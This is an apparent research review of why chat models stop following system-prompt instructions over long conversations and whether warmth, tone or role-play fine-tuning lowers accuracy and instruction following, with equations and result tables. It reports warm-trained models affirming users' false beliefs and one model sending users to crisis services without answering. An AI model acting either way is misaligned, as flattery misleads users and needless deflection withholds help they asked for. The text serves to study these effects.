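A language model learns by predicting how text continues, and most text continues the way it began. If the last ten replies in a conversation were plain paragraphs, another plain paragraph is a likely continuation, even if the system prompt specifies bullet points.

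The chatbot pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment showed this kind of imitation. As the conversation went on, the chatbot under test followed its own system prompt less and its partner's more, although it saw only the partner's messages, not its prompt. For example, a chatbot with the French prompt might become more joyful while talking to one whose prompt asked for joy. Fading attention alone would explain why a chatbot returns to its default manner, but not why it becomes more like its partner.

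Li and colleagues also tested whether a conflicting system prompt on the partner's side caused the drift, by running conversations in which the partner had no system prompt. They concluded that it did not. Imitation could still be a cause, because the model can also copy a partner that speaks in the default manner.

A more direct test is to change the earlier replies and leave the instructions alone. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, did this with IHEval, a benchmark in which the user's format instructions sometimes contradict the system prompt. The model should then obey the system prompt. They compared three versions of the same conversations:

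- The original version kept the earlier replies, which often followed the user's conflicting format.
- A neutral version replaced each earlier reply with "I understand. Let me help you with your request."
- A clean version used replies that GPT-4o had written to the user's earlier messages after Liu and colleagues removed the conflicting instructions.

In every subset tested, adherence to the system prompt was lowest with the original replies, higher with the neutral ones and highest with the clean ones. The neutral replies are very short, so they may have helped partly by leaving less text to compete for attention. But the clean replies are full answers and helped more, so the content of the earlier replies had an effect apart from their length.

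When a model copies its own earlier mistakes, even a very low initial error rate can produce a long decline in adherence. For example, if a hypothetical model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each reply until it first does so, then breaks it in every later reply, adherence at turn 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. This decline doesn't require any change in the model's attention, so a falling curve alone is not evidence that attention is fading.

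Liu and colleagues' main results also suggest that conflict matters more than the mere presence of earlier turns. The table gives the percentage of instructions or prompts that passed, averaged over IFEval's strict and loose scores. ISE is Llama 3.1 8B further trained to distinguish system text from user text.

| Model | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
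|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 42.1 | 36.0 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 75.1 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 85.6 | 27.7 | 25.8 |

When the system prompt and the user agreed, the three models without ISE scored about the same or higher when the conversation included earlier turns. Every model scored lower when the two conflicted. But the multi-turn conversations are short, so they show little about what happens over fifty turns.

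Llama 3.1 8B scores higher in multi-turn conflicts than in single-turn ones, which seems to contradict the general pattern. This is likely because the multi-turn set includes conversations in which only an earlier message contradicts the system prompt. Those are probably easier than the single-turn test, in which the current message always contradicts it.

ISE, which is not tone training, raised Llama's score in single-turn conflicts by almost 12 points but lowered it in multi-turn conflicts by almost 19. A developer who tested only single-turn conflicts would have missed the decline.

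### Position and content

A system prompt also moves further from the latest message as the conversation grows, so distance could matter apart from attention and imitation. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving the system prompt to the end of the input, just before the reply. They measured the influence of each role (system, user or assistant) by deleting its text and calculating how much the model's predictions changed:

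$$I(R) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{full input}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{input without } R)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 when deleting the text does not change the distribution. When the model disobeyed the system prompt, the user's text had more influence than the system prompt even if the system prompt came last, so distance alone does not explain these failures. However, the measurement covers only the first token of each reply, and a model can start a reply the same way whether or not it will later exceed a word limit.

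In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared the effects of an instruction's position and content when models had to check a set of files. The instruction specified a method, such as opening each file individually instead of using a tool that reads them all at once. In 192 sessions, Shin put the same instruction in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool description, or repeated it. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in the tool description to 65% when it was repeated.

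Content made a bigger difference. Shin reports the effects as $\eta^2$, the fraction of the variation in compliance that a factor accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

It was 0.358 for content, meaning how the request was framed, and 0.089 for position, so about four times as large for content. The user might forbid batch reading, claim to be a senior auditor, mention a deadline or just ask the model to "check these files". All six models had a compliance rate of 0% with the "check these files" request, while some other framings brought several models to 100%.

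The four-to-one ratio depends on the framings and positions Shin chose, because more extreme choices would increase either figure. Shin also attributes the 0.358 to a separate 240-session experiment on framing, so the two figures may not come from the same data. The sessions test tool-use procedures rather than standing instructions in long conversations, so they support the narrower conclusion that moving an instruction helps little if its wording leaves the model an easier alternative.

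The fifty-turn conversations from Canaverde and colleagues are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. When a user replaced an instruction, adherence returned to about its first-turn level. This may be because the new instruction was close to the next reply, which would help if distance or attention matters. It may also be because the model had not yet broken the new instruction, so there were no lapses to copy.

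### Does the decline level off?

Imitation does not have to produce an endless decline, because a model may return to the rule after a lapse. If it lapses with probability $p$ per reply and recovers with probability $r$, adherence settles at

$$\frac{r}{p + r}$$

If the lapse rate is 1%, as in the invented example, adherence levels off at 75% with a 3% recovery rate and at 50% with a 1% recovery rate. The model can therefore be of little use even if its adherence stops falling.

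Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that real drift levels off too. At each turn they compare the tested model's token probabilities, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, which they treat as a model that keeps to the goal. The KL divergence between the two is $D_t$, and they describe its course with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The function $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random variation (not Shin's $\eta^2$), and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. The *equilibrium* $D^*$ is the level of divergence at which the average change is zero. Divergence tends to fall when it is above $D^*$ and rise when it is below.

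The idea was tested on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style over eight turns. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily.

Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A model judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Results were less consistent on the rewriting task. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA 3.1 70B, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

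To estimate these equilibria, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

The equilibrium is then $-a/b$. All the slopes $b$ were negative, and Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls the model back towards equilibrium. But random noise produces a negative slope without any such force. Suppose each turn's divergence is a fixed mean $\mu$ plus independent noise $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The change is $e_{t+1} - e_t$, so an unusually high value will usually precede a fall, simply because the next value is more likely to be ordinary. The expected slope is

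$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e_{t+1} - e_t,\; e_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(e_t)} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1$$

and the line explains half of the variation in the changes. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05, and both lines explained 49% of the variation. These results are almost exactly what pure noise would give.

Pure noise around a constant mean would still be good news, since it would mean that the model was not drifting. The more serious problem is that the slope is also negative when divergence rises steadily. If it rises by $c$ per turn, the expected slope is roughly

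$$b = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + c^2V}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the turn numbers. Eight turns give seven changes, starting from turns 1 to 7, for which $V$ is 4. If divergence rises each turn by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the slope is −0.8. The regression would report an equilibrium where none exists.

One of the fitted slopes contradicts the theory. The recurrence multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $1 + b$ at each turn, so the distance shrinks only if $b$ is between −2 and 0. For LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which implies swings that grow every turn. This is probably due to a very small sample. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if each line were fitted to only seven points.

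The flat divergence curves are better evidence than the regressions, but they cover too few turns to settle whether adherence stabilizes in long conversations. At SEQUOR's average rate of decline, adherence to a single instruction would fall by about four percentage points over eight turns, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also measures adherence only indirectly, because a model can word its responses differently and still follow every instruction. The evidence for reminders is stronger, because both Li and colleagues and Zhu and Yuan also found that repeating an instruction helps.

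### What tone training could make worse

None of these experiments trained a model to change its tone, so the following is inference from the causes above. If tone training speeds up the decline, it most likely does so by giving the model more of its own mistakes to imitate. The training might make a model slightly more likely to break a format rule, for example by adding a sympathetic sentence before the required three bullet points. That reply then stays in the conversation as an example for the next one. In the invented model with a 3% recovery rate, raising the lapse rate from 1% to 2% lowers adherence by one percentage point at turn 1 and by about 15 points at turn 50, from 78% to 63%. A loss too small to notice in a single-answer test could therefore lead to a much faster decline.

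The same process could strengthen the trained tone. Every warm reply makes another more likely, which is harmless if the standing instructions allow warmth. But if the system prompt includes "Use no emotional language", the growing history of warm replies would compete with that instruction more strongly at every turn.

Tone training could affect instruction following by changing the model's attention to the system prompt, but this effect is harder to predict. Li and colleagues found that training on human feedback increased LLaMA2-7B's attention to the system prompt, so fine-tuning can change this attention, and tone training could conceivably reduce it. If tone training made replies longer, the added text would also compete with the system prompt for attention. However, Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model was writing, so longer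 replies may matter less than extra turns.

Tone training has no effect on where an instruction stands in the input, so position is the least likely route.

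## Does training a tone or character make single answers worse?

Training a chat model to be warm can make its single answers less accurate. In an experiment published in *Nature*, five warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the warmth, because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can lower accuracy similarly without changing the tone. Training a model to play characters seems to reduce its general ability only slightly, but some of the evidence comes from comparing role-play models with models that had never been trained to chat.

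These experiments vary the training but not the length of the conversation. Most measure how accurately a model answers a single request, not how well it follows instructions over many turns, and a wrong answer can still follow every instruction. At most, the results can show that the training makes a model worse from the start, not that it makes the model decline faster as a conversation goes on.

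### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to be warmer. They took the training conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 chats donated by ChatGPT users. They sorted the chats into six types, such as factual, creative and advice, and drew equally from each so that the models would not learn to be warm in only one kind of task. The resulting set had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy.

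The researchers measured a text's warmth with GPT-2, a small early language model, by comparing the text's probability after a phrase like "My friend said" with its probability after one like "The stranger said". The trained models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

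Each model then answered 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative). Another 125 prompts, from the MASK benchmark, tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators.

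| Test | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| MASK disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between models and tests in a regression, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test, and the average relative increase was 60.3%. The relative increase is high partly because the original models rarely made some of these errors.

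*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers of the paper with the same title, gives examples of the errors. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it might praise the idea, which most models would call a hoax.

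The abstract of the *Nature* article gives a much larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four test averages reaches 10 points, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain the difference. The range may refer to particular models under the hardest conditions, in which the user also states a false belief or mentions an emotion. Their chart for Qwen-32B includes such conditions, and its scale extends to a loss of 25 points. For a plain question, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

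### False beliefs and sadness

In one version of the same questions, the user adds a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models made more errors on this version, but the increase was larger for the warm models, and the gap between the two was 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues call this *sycophancy*, by which they mean affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

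Other versions added a remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the warm models' gap from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

The result for false beliefs is more worrying for an operator with a system prompt, since users also push against standing instructions. But giving in to a demand is different from agreeing with a false claim, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether warm models also give in more easily to demands.

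### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can have side effects that have nothing to do with the style of the new replies, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general ability, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the extra errors of the four larger models, but Llama-8B may have made some of its extra errors because it lost knowledge.

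The warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference in length accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, the regression still gives a 6.99-point increase in errors. Shorter replies could matter more for following instructions than for getting facts right, for instance if the system prompt sets a minimum length.

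In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', significantly so in 79% of conditions. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become worse too.

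This comparison is less controlled for GPT-4o than for the other two models because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't allow identical settings. The researchers used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 for the cold version and 0.25 for the warm one. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, which normally does less damage. Mistral-Small and Llama-8B had no cold version, although their errors count towards the average.

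In the last check, Ibrahim and colleagues did no training and instead put their instructions for warmth into the system prompts of the same three models. Accuracy again fell in many conditions, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, came when users stated false beliefs. Because a system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, it can't erase anything the model has learned. These drops are therefore good evidence that warmth itself lowers accuracy, at least when the user is wrong.

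### A control without a change of tone

The cold models were trained to change tone in the opposite direction, so they don't isolate the effect of training that leaves the tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that most of the damage comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the tests. The ShareGPT training data consists of rambling conversations, often several turns long, while the tests mostly consist of single questions with definite answers.

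Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations in three versions. The neutral version kept ChatGPT's original replies. The warm version had replies rewritten with the *Nature* study's warmth prompt. The adaptive version varied the tone by topic, with direct answers to coding questions and warm ones to personal problems. They trained three models with about eight billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They then tested the models on eleven test sets covering mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, medicine, truthfulness, honesty under pressure, sycophancy, safety and empathy.

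The neutral models often lost as much as the warm ones or more. The table gives some of the clearest cases, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Starting score | Change, neutral | Change, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 39 | −14 | +2 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | −9 | −9 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 82 | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen3, HumanEval (coding) | 76 | −13 | −13 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82 | −27 | −23 |
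| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | −14 | −5 |

Without the empathy test, where warm models should do better, the three models and ten remaining tests give 30 comparisons. The neutral model lost at least as much as the warm one in 17 of them, the warm model scored lower in 11, and both improved in the other two. Nine of the 17 came from the DeepSeek model and only three from Llama.

On the three question sets that both studies scored for accuracy, the warm models averaged about 0.4 points higher than the neutral ones, which is practically no difference. The difference varied by model. Llama and Qwen3 each lost four points more on TriviaQA with warm training than with neutral training, while the DeepSeek model lost nine points less.

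The original Llama model scores 59% on MedQA in the training results and 55% in the prompting results, although its scores on the other ten tests match. A four-point change after training may therefore not be caused by the training.

The 11-point gap for false beliefs, among the strongest results in the *Nature* study, also has no neutral-tone control yet. In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, models give opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user has stated a view. The original models already chose the user's answer in 94% to 96% of cases, which left almost no room for warmth to make them more agreeable. The scores look less extreme in the published tables because Shi and colleagues multiplied them by ten.

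### Why the two controls disagree

Cold rewriting and untouched old replies are different comparisons. Let $w$ be the effect of warmth on accuracy, $c$ the effect of coldness, and $g$ the effect of having a newer model rewrite ChatGPT's old replies, apart from any change of tone. Ignoring interactions between them, the two studies measure

$$\text{warm} - \text{cold} = w - c$$

$$\text{warm} - \text{neutral} = w + g$$

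Neither difference equals $w$. The first comparison overstates the harm from warmth if a direct, concise style makes answers more accurate, as the improvement in Llama-70B after cold training suggests it can. The second comparison understates the harm if rewriting cleans up the old replies, because only the warm model in that comparison benefits. Suppose that warmth lowers accuracy by 4 points, coldness raises it by 3 and rewriting raises it by 4. The first comparison would then show a loss of 7 points, and the second would show no loss.

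The amount of training differed too. If each conversation counts as one example, Ibrahim and colleagues' open models had received about 200 updates when they were tested, while Shi and colleagues' had received about 500, at twice the learning rate. A model can forget more when it is trained longer on mismatched data. The models in the *Nature* study's cold control were also at least four times larger than any of Shi and colleagues' models. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies, lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study and had no cold version. The two sets of results are compatible because fine-tuning may weaken small models whatever the tone, while larger models may still perform well unless the new replies are warm.

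Shi and colleagues' experiments with system prompts complicate their claim that warmth is not the root cause. They compared a prompt for direct, concise answers with the warmth prompt from the *Nature* study, without training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, warm | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.2 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
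| TruthfulQA | 82.0 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| MedQA | 75.6 | 73.2 | 55.0 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 91.5 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 64.6 |

Most scores fell, some by more than ten points, and distribution shift from training cannot be the reason. Part of the drop may still come from wording, since TriviaQA requires an exact match and a chatty model can phrase a correct answer in a way that is marked wrong. A third prompt, which asked for warmth only on emotional topics, avoided nearly all of the loss. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.6% on TriviaQA and Llama scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA, both higher than with the direct prompt.

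### A mathematics score that depends on format

Llama's GSM8K result in the last table is odd, because a request for warmth should not raise an arithmetic score from 39% to 65%. The starting score is also far too low. In *RoleMRC*, a study of role-play training, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured 77% for the same model with eight worked examples in the prompt.

The likely explanation is the answer format. Shi and colleagues' standard prompt instructs the model to answer directly and concisely, and their sample GSM8K question requires structured data containing only a number. A model that follows these instructions will often skip the intermediate steps, and small models make many more mistakes without them. The warmth prompt encourages a conversational answer, which leaves room for those steps. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that the detailed prompt serves as scaffolding for the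 model's reasoning.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they added an emotional remark to a sample of GSM8K questions, the original Llama's score rose from 44% to 55%. The remark contains nothing useful for solving the problems, so it probably changed how the model set out its answers.

Llama's 14-point loss after neutral training is therefore weak evidence that the model became worse at mathematics. It may have started to write fewer steps or to break the required format more often. Breaking the format would be a failure to follow instructions, which can't be told apart from an arithmetic error by the score alone.

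The DeepSeek model's 27-point loss may have a related cause. That model normally reasons at length before it answers, and training on the ShareGPT replies, which contain no such reasoning, could have taught it to answer straight away. The training would still have caused the loss, but by teaching the model to imitate short replies rather than to adopt a tone.

### Matching the tone to the task

If distribution shift causes the damage, training on data that resemble the tests should cause less of it. Shi and colleagues built such a training set from 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of public datasets, including GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each example, one always warm and the other in a tone that suited the source: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for users' mistaken claims, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

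Both versions did much less harm than the ShareGPT data. The always-warm version left Llama's TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA scores unchanged, and the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score stayed at 82%. Some losses remained, however:

| Model | Always warm | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | MASK −23 | HumanEval −11, MASK −8 |
| Qwen3 | MASK −9, medical reasoning −6 | Safety −8 |
| DeepSeek | MASK −13 | MASK −6 |

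The table lists losses of more than five points, except on the empathy test, where Qwen3 became slightly worse with both versions. The coding loss is easy to understand because the training set contains no programming examples. The eight-point loss on safety is more troubling because the set includes 400 safety questions with professional answers.

Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement over ShareGPT to the closer match between training and tests, but the new dataset is also less than a third as large. At the same batch size, training on it takes about 150 updates instead of 500, and less training usually causes less forgetting regardless of the data. The models were also trained on several of the tests' question types, which could offset a loss elsewhere. Training on a neutral version of the new data would help separate these effects, but Shi and colleagues didn't do this.

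The experiment does allow a comparison of two tones on the same questions. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, which test factual accuracy, the always-warm models equalled or beat the adaptive ones in all three families. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, the always-warm models scored lower in all three families, by 15, 29 and 7 points. The always-warm ShareGPT versions also scored lower, by 28, 3 and 15 points. MASK has only 125 questions and its scores are noisy, but the always-warm models did worse in all six comparisons. Warmth seems to do more harm when someone presses the model than when they simply ask it a question, which fits the *Nature* result for false beliefs.

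The evidence on emotion is less consistent. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions and tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models along with the versions trained on the new data. The original Llama had the worst result, with its accuracy in medical reasoning falling from 43% to 29%, partly because it sent some users to crisis services without answering the question. The always-warm Llama fell only from 53% to 49%. This shows that warmth training need not make a model more sensitive to emotion. It doesn't contradict the *Nature* study's finding about sadness, because the training here included medical questions.

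### Role-play training and general ability

Training a model to play characters changes more than its tone, but two studies report that it causes little loss of general ability. The studies start from different models, so they support this conclusion in different ways.

In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two finished chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ordinary ethics. One such character is a community leader who puts personal gain ahead of the neighbourhood. When Qwen played technical experts, the share of decisions that favoured the character's values rose from 6% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning.

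General ability changed little. Qwen's scores on GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) stayed within a point of the original, while TruthfulQA fell by about three. Llama lost 2.5 to 3.3 points on GPQA, or about 11 to 15 of the 448 questions. The Llama results need some caution because its starting score on MMLU is 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lu and colleagues measured 68% for Llama-3.1-8B. A score as low as 34% again suggests a problem with the answer format, and it would hide a loss of knowledge.

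Lai and colleagues did not train a model to adopt a tone or test instruction following with IFEval. They ran a role-play benchmark that includes instructions, but scored it by word overlap with a reference answer, which cannot show whether a reply kept to a word limit. Each dilemma in the study also calls for a single decision, so the study does not test long conversations.

Lu and colleagues used IFEval, but they started from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Their training data combined role-play with general material, and half of the SFT examples were ordinary instructions. When they say that role-play training preserved general ability, they mean compared with the base model. The table also includes the companies' own chat versions and shows the percentage of instructions followed under strict scoring.

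| IFEval | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Company's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7 | 42.1 | 46.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 65.7 |

Role-play training improved instruction following over the base models, greatly for Llama and moderately for Qwen, but the role-play models are 11 and 18 points worse than the chat versions. Neither comparison shows the effect of adding a persona to a chat model. The improvement over the base models includes the benefit of learning to follow instructions at all, and the comparison with the chat versions is between a small training set and a company's entire programme of chat training.

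Lu and colleagues also report that "multi-turn instruction-following" fell slightly after DPO, from 91.5% to 90.5% for Llama and from 91.0% to 86.75% for Qwen. In each two-turn conversation, the user asks a question, the character declines to answer, and the user insists. The test checks whether the character then responds correctly, so it measures how the model reacts to a new demand, not whether it keeps following an earlier one.

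The most relevant comparison in their results is between Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B, a role-play model they did not train, and the Llama chat version its developer fine-tuned it from. On IFEval, Humanish followed 55.2% of instructions and the original followed 57.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Humanish's average over nine general tests was slightly higher than the original's.

Humanish did much worse when the instruction was part of a role. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the system prompt describes a character and sets a rule for the reply, such as using three bullet points or no punctuation. According to a GPT-4 judge, the original chat model obeyed the rule in 44.3% of cases and Humanish in 19.6%. Humanish also scored lower on speaking in the character's style, with 49.8% compared with the original's 84.5%, so it did not neglect the rule in order to stay in character. It seems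 to have become less responsive to the system prompt in general, perhaps because its training gave it a strong manner of its own. This is a single model without a neutral-tone control, and Lu and colleagues do not describe how its developer trained it. They also trained their own models on role-play examples with such rules, and those models obeyed the rules in 53% to 80% of cases.

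## How can learning a tone weaken instruction following?

Fine-tuning teaches a chat model whatever its example replies have in common, including features the developer never meant to teach. In the clearest measured case, Shi, Kou and Zhou (*InstructReplay*, 2026) trained three small models on new facts. The models' accuracy on IFEval fell by an average of 44.9 percentage points, and their replies shrank to about a tenth of their former length. Tone training could do similar damage. It could also create habits that override contrary instructions, or reduce the model's attention to the user's text.

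The studies in this section vary the training data or the kind of instruction, but not tone or conversation length. They are therefore evidence about whether fine-tuning weakens instruction following from the start of a conversation, not whether it makes instruction following decline faster as the conversation continues.

### What the training loss rewards

SFT changes the weights to reduce a *loss*, which is high when the model gives the example reply a low probability:

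$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the example reply, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the request and the reply so far.

This formula applies to every token in the examples, whether or not it conveys warmth. If every example opens with a sympathetic sentence, answers in one paragraph, agrees with the user and stops after 60 words, the model lowers its loss by learning all four features. The push towards each example token is proportional to $1 - p_\theta$, so tokens that the model already gives a high probability cause little change. Most of the change comes from places where the examples differ from the model's usual replies. If the original model often uses bullet points and the examples never do, training pushes it away from bullet points as well as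 towards warmth.

The model learns how long its replies should be by learning when to produce the token that ends them. As a simplification, suppose it ends the reply with the same probability $q$ after every token, so the average length is $1/q$. The original models' general answers were roughly 340 tokens long, and the factual answers in Shi, Kou and Zhou's training data were roughly 30. Shortening replies from 340 tokens to 30 only requires raising $q$ from 0.3% to 3.3%.

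These features spread to other requests because all requests pass through the same weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derived the effect for a small network that stores facts. Each request is a vector $k$, and the network turns it into an internal state $h$. Training on $n$ new examples moves the state of an old request $a$ at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

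where $\delta_b$ is the error on example $b$, $k_b^\top k_a$ is the similarity between the two requests, $\alpha$ is the similarity that all requests share, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error. Errors peculiar to one example largely cancel out, while errors that point the same way add up. With 1,000 examples and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the average error acts on every request, old or new, with a weight of 0.5. Each example's own error acts on its own request with an extra weight of only 0.0005.

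Palit and colleagues studied facts, but length, layout and tone are features that many examples share. If the same algebra roughly holds in a chat model, the model should learn these features early and apply them widely.

Shi, Kou and Zhou found an example by accident. One of their training sets included 1,920 answers to academic questions, and 986 of these began with an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with nothing between them. After training, one model's probability of starting its answers to MMLU questions with such a block rose from zero to about 0.3. Removing the blocks from the data and retraining eliminated this behavior.

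### Why the replies became short

In their main experiment, Shi, Kou and Zhou used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, all finished chat models. They trained one copy of each on 9,600 questions and answers about energy and engineering, and another copy on 9,600 about recent biomedical research, making six fine-tuned models. The table shows their average results.

| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Median reply before (words) | Median reply after (words) |
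|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | none | none |

Shi, Kou and Zhou have no reply lengths for MMLU because they only compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer options. SmolLM3's IFEval score fell the most, from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training, while its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points.

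One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging the friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words without a capital letter. After the biomedical training, its entire reply was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The capital P breaks the rule. The model had reverted to writing a single ordinary sentence, like the answers it was trained on, and such sentences start with a capital. The reply's shortness did not directly cause the failure, since a shorter text has fewer places for a capital letter.

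The losses by type of instruction fit this explanation. Compliance with length rules fell only from 59% to 48%, probably because a very short reply satisfies any upper limit. Compliance with rules about required opening or closing phrases fell from 90% to 13%. For formats such as lists and sections, it fell from 90% to 35%, since a one-sentence reply has no room for three sections.

Shi, Kou and Zhou then compared 60 fine-tuned models, made with ten training methods. The models that kept more of their original reply length also tended to keep more of their IFEval accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures).

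But length is partly a sign of a broader change, so preserving length alone would probably not preserve instruction following. On IFEval prompts that the original model had passed, replies less than a quarter as long as the original failed 70% of the time, compared with 20% for those within about 25% of its length and 49% for those more than 25% longer. Even at about the original length, models with standard fine-tuning failed on 12 of 28 prompts (43%), compared with 10% for models trained with the remedy described next.

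### Replaying the original model's answers

The remedy keeps the model close to its old behaviour on ordinary requests while it learns the new facts. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, coding and translation. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

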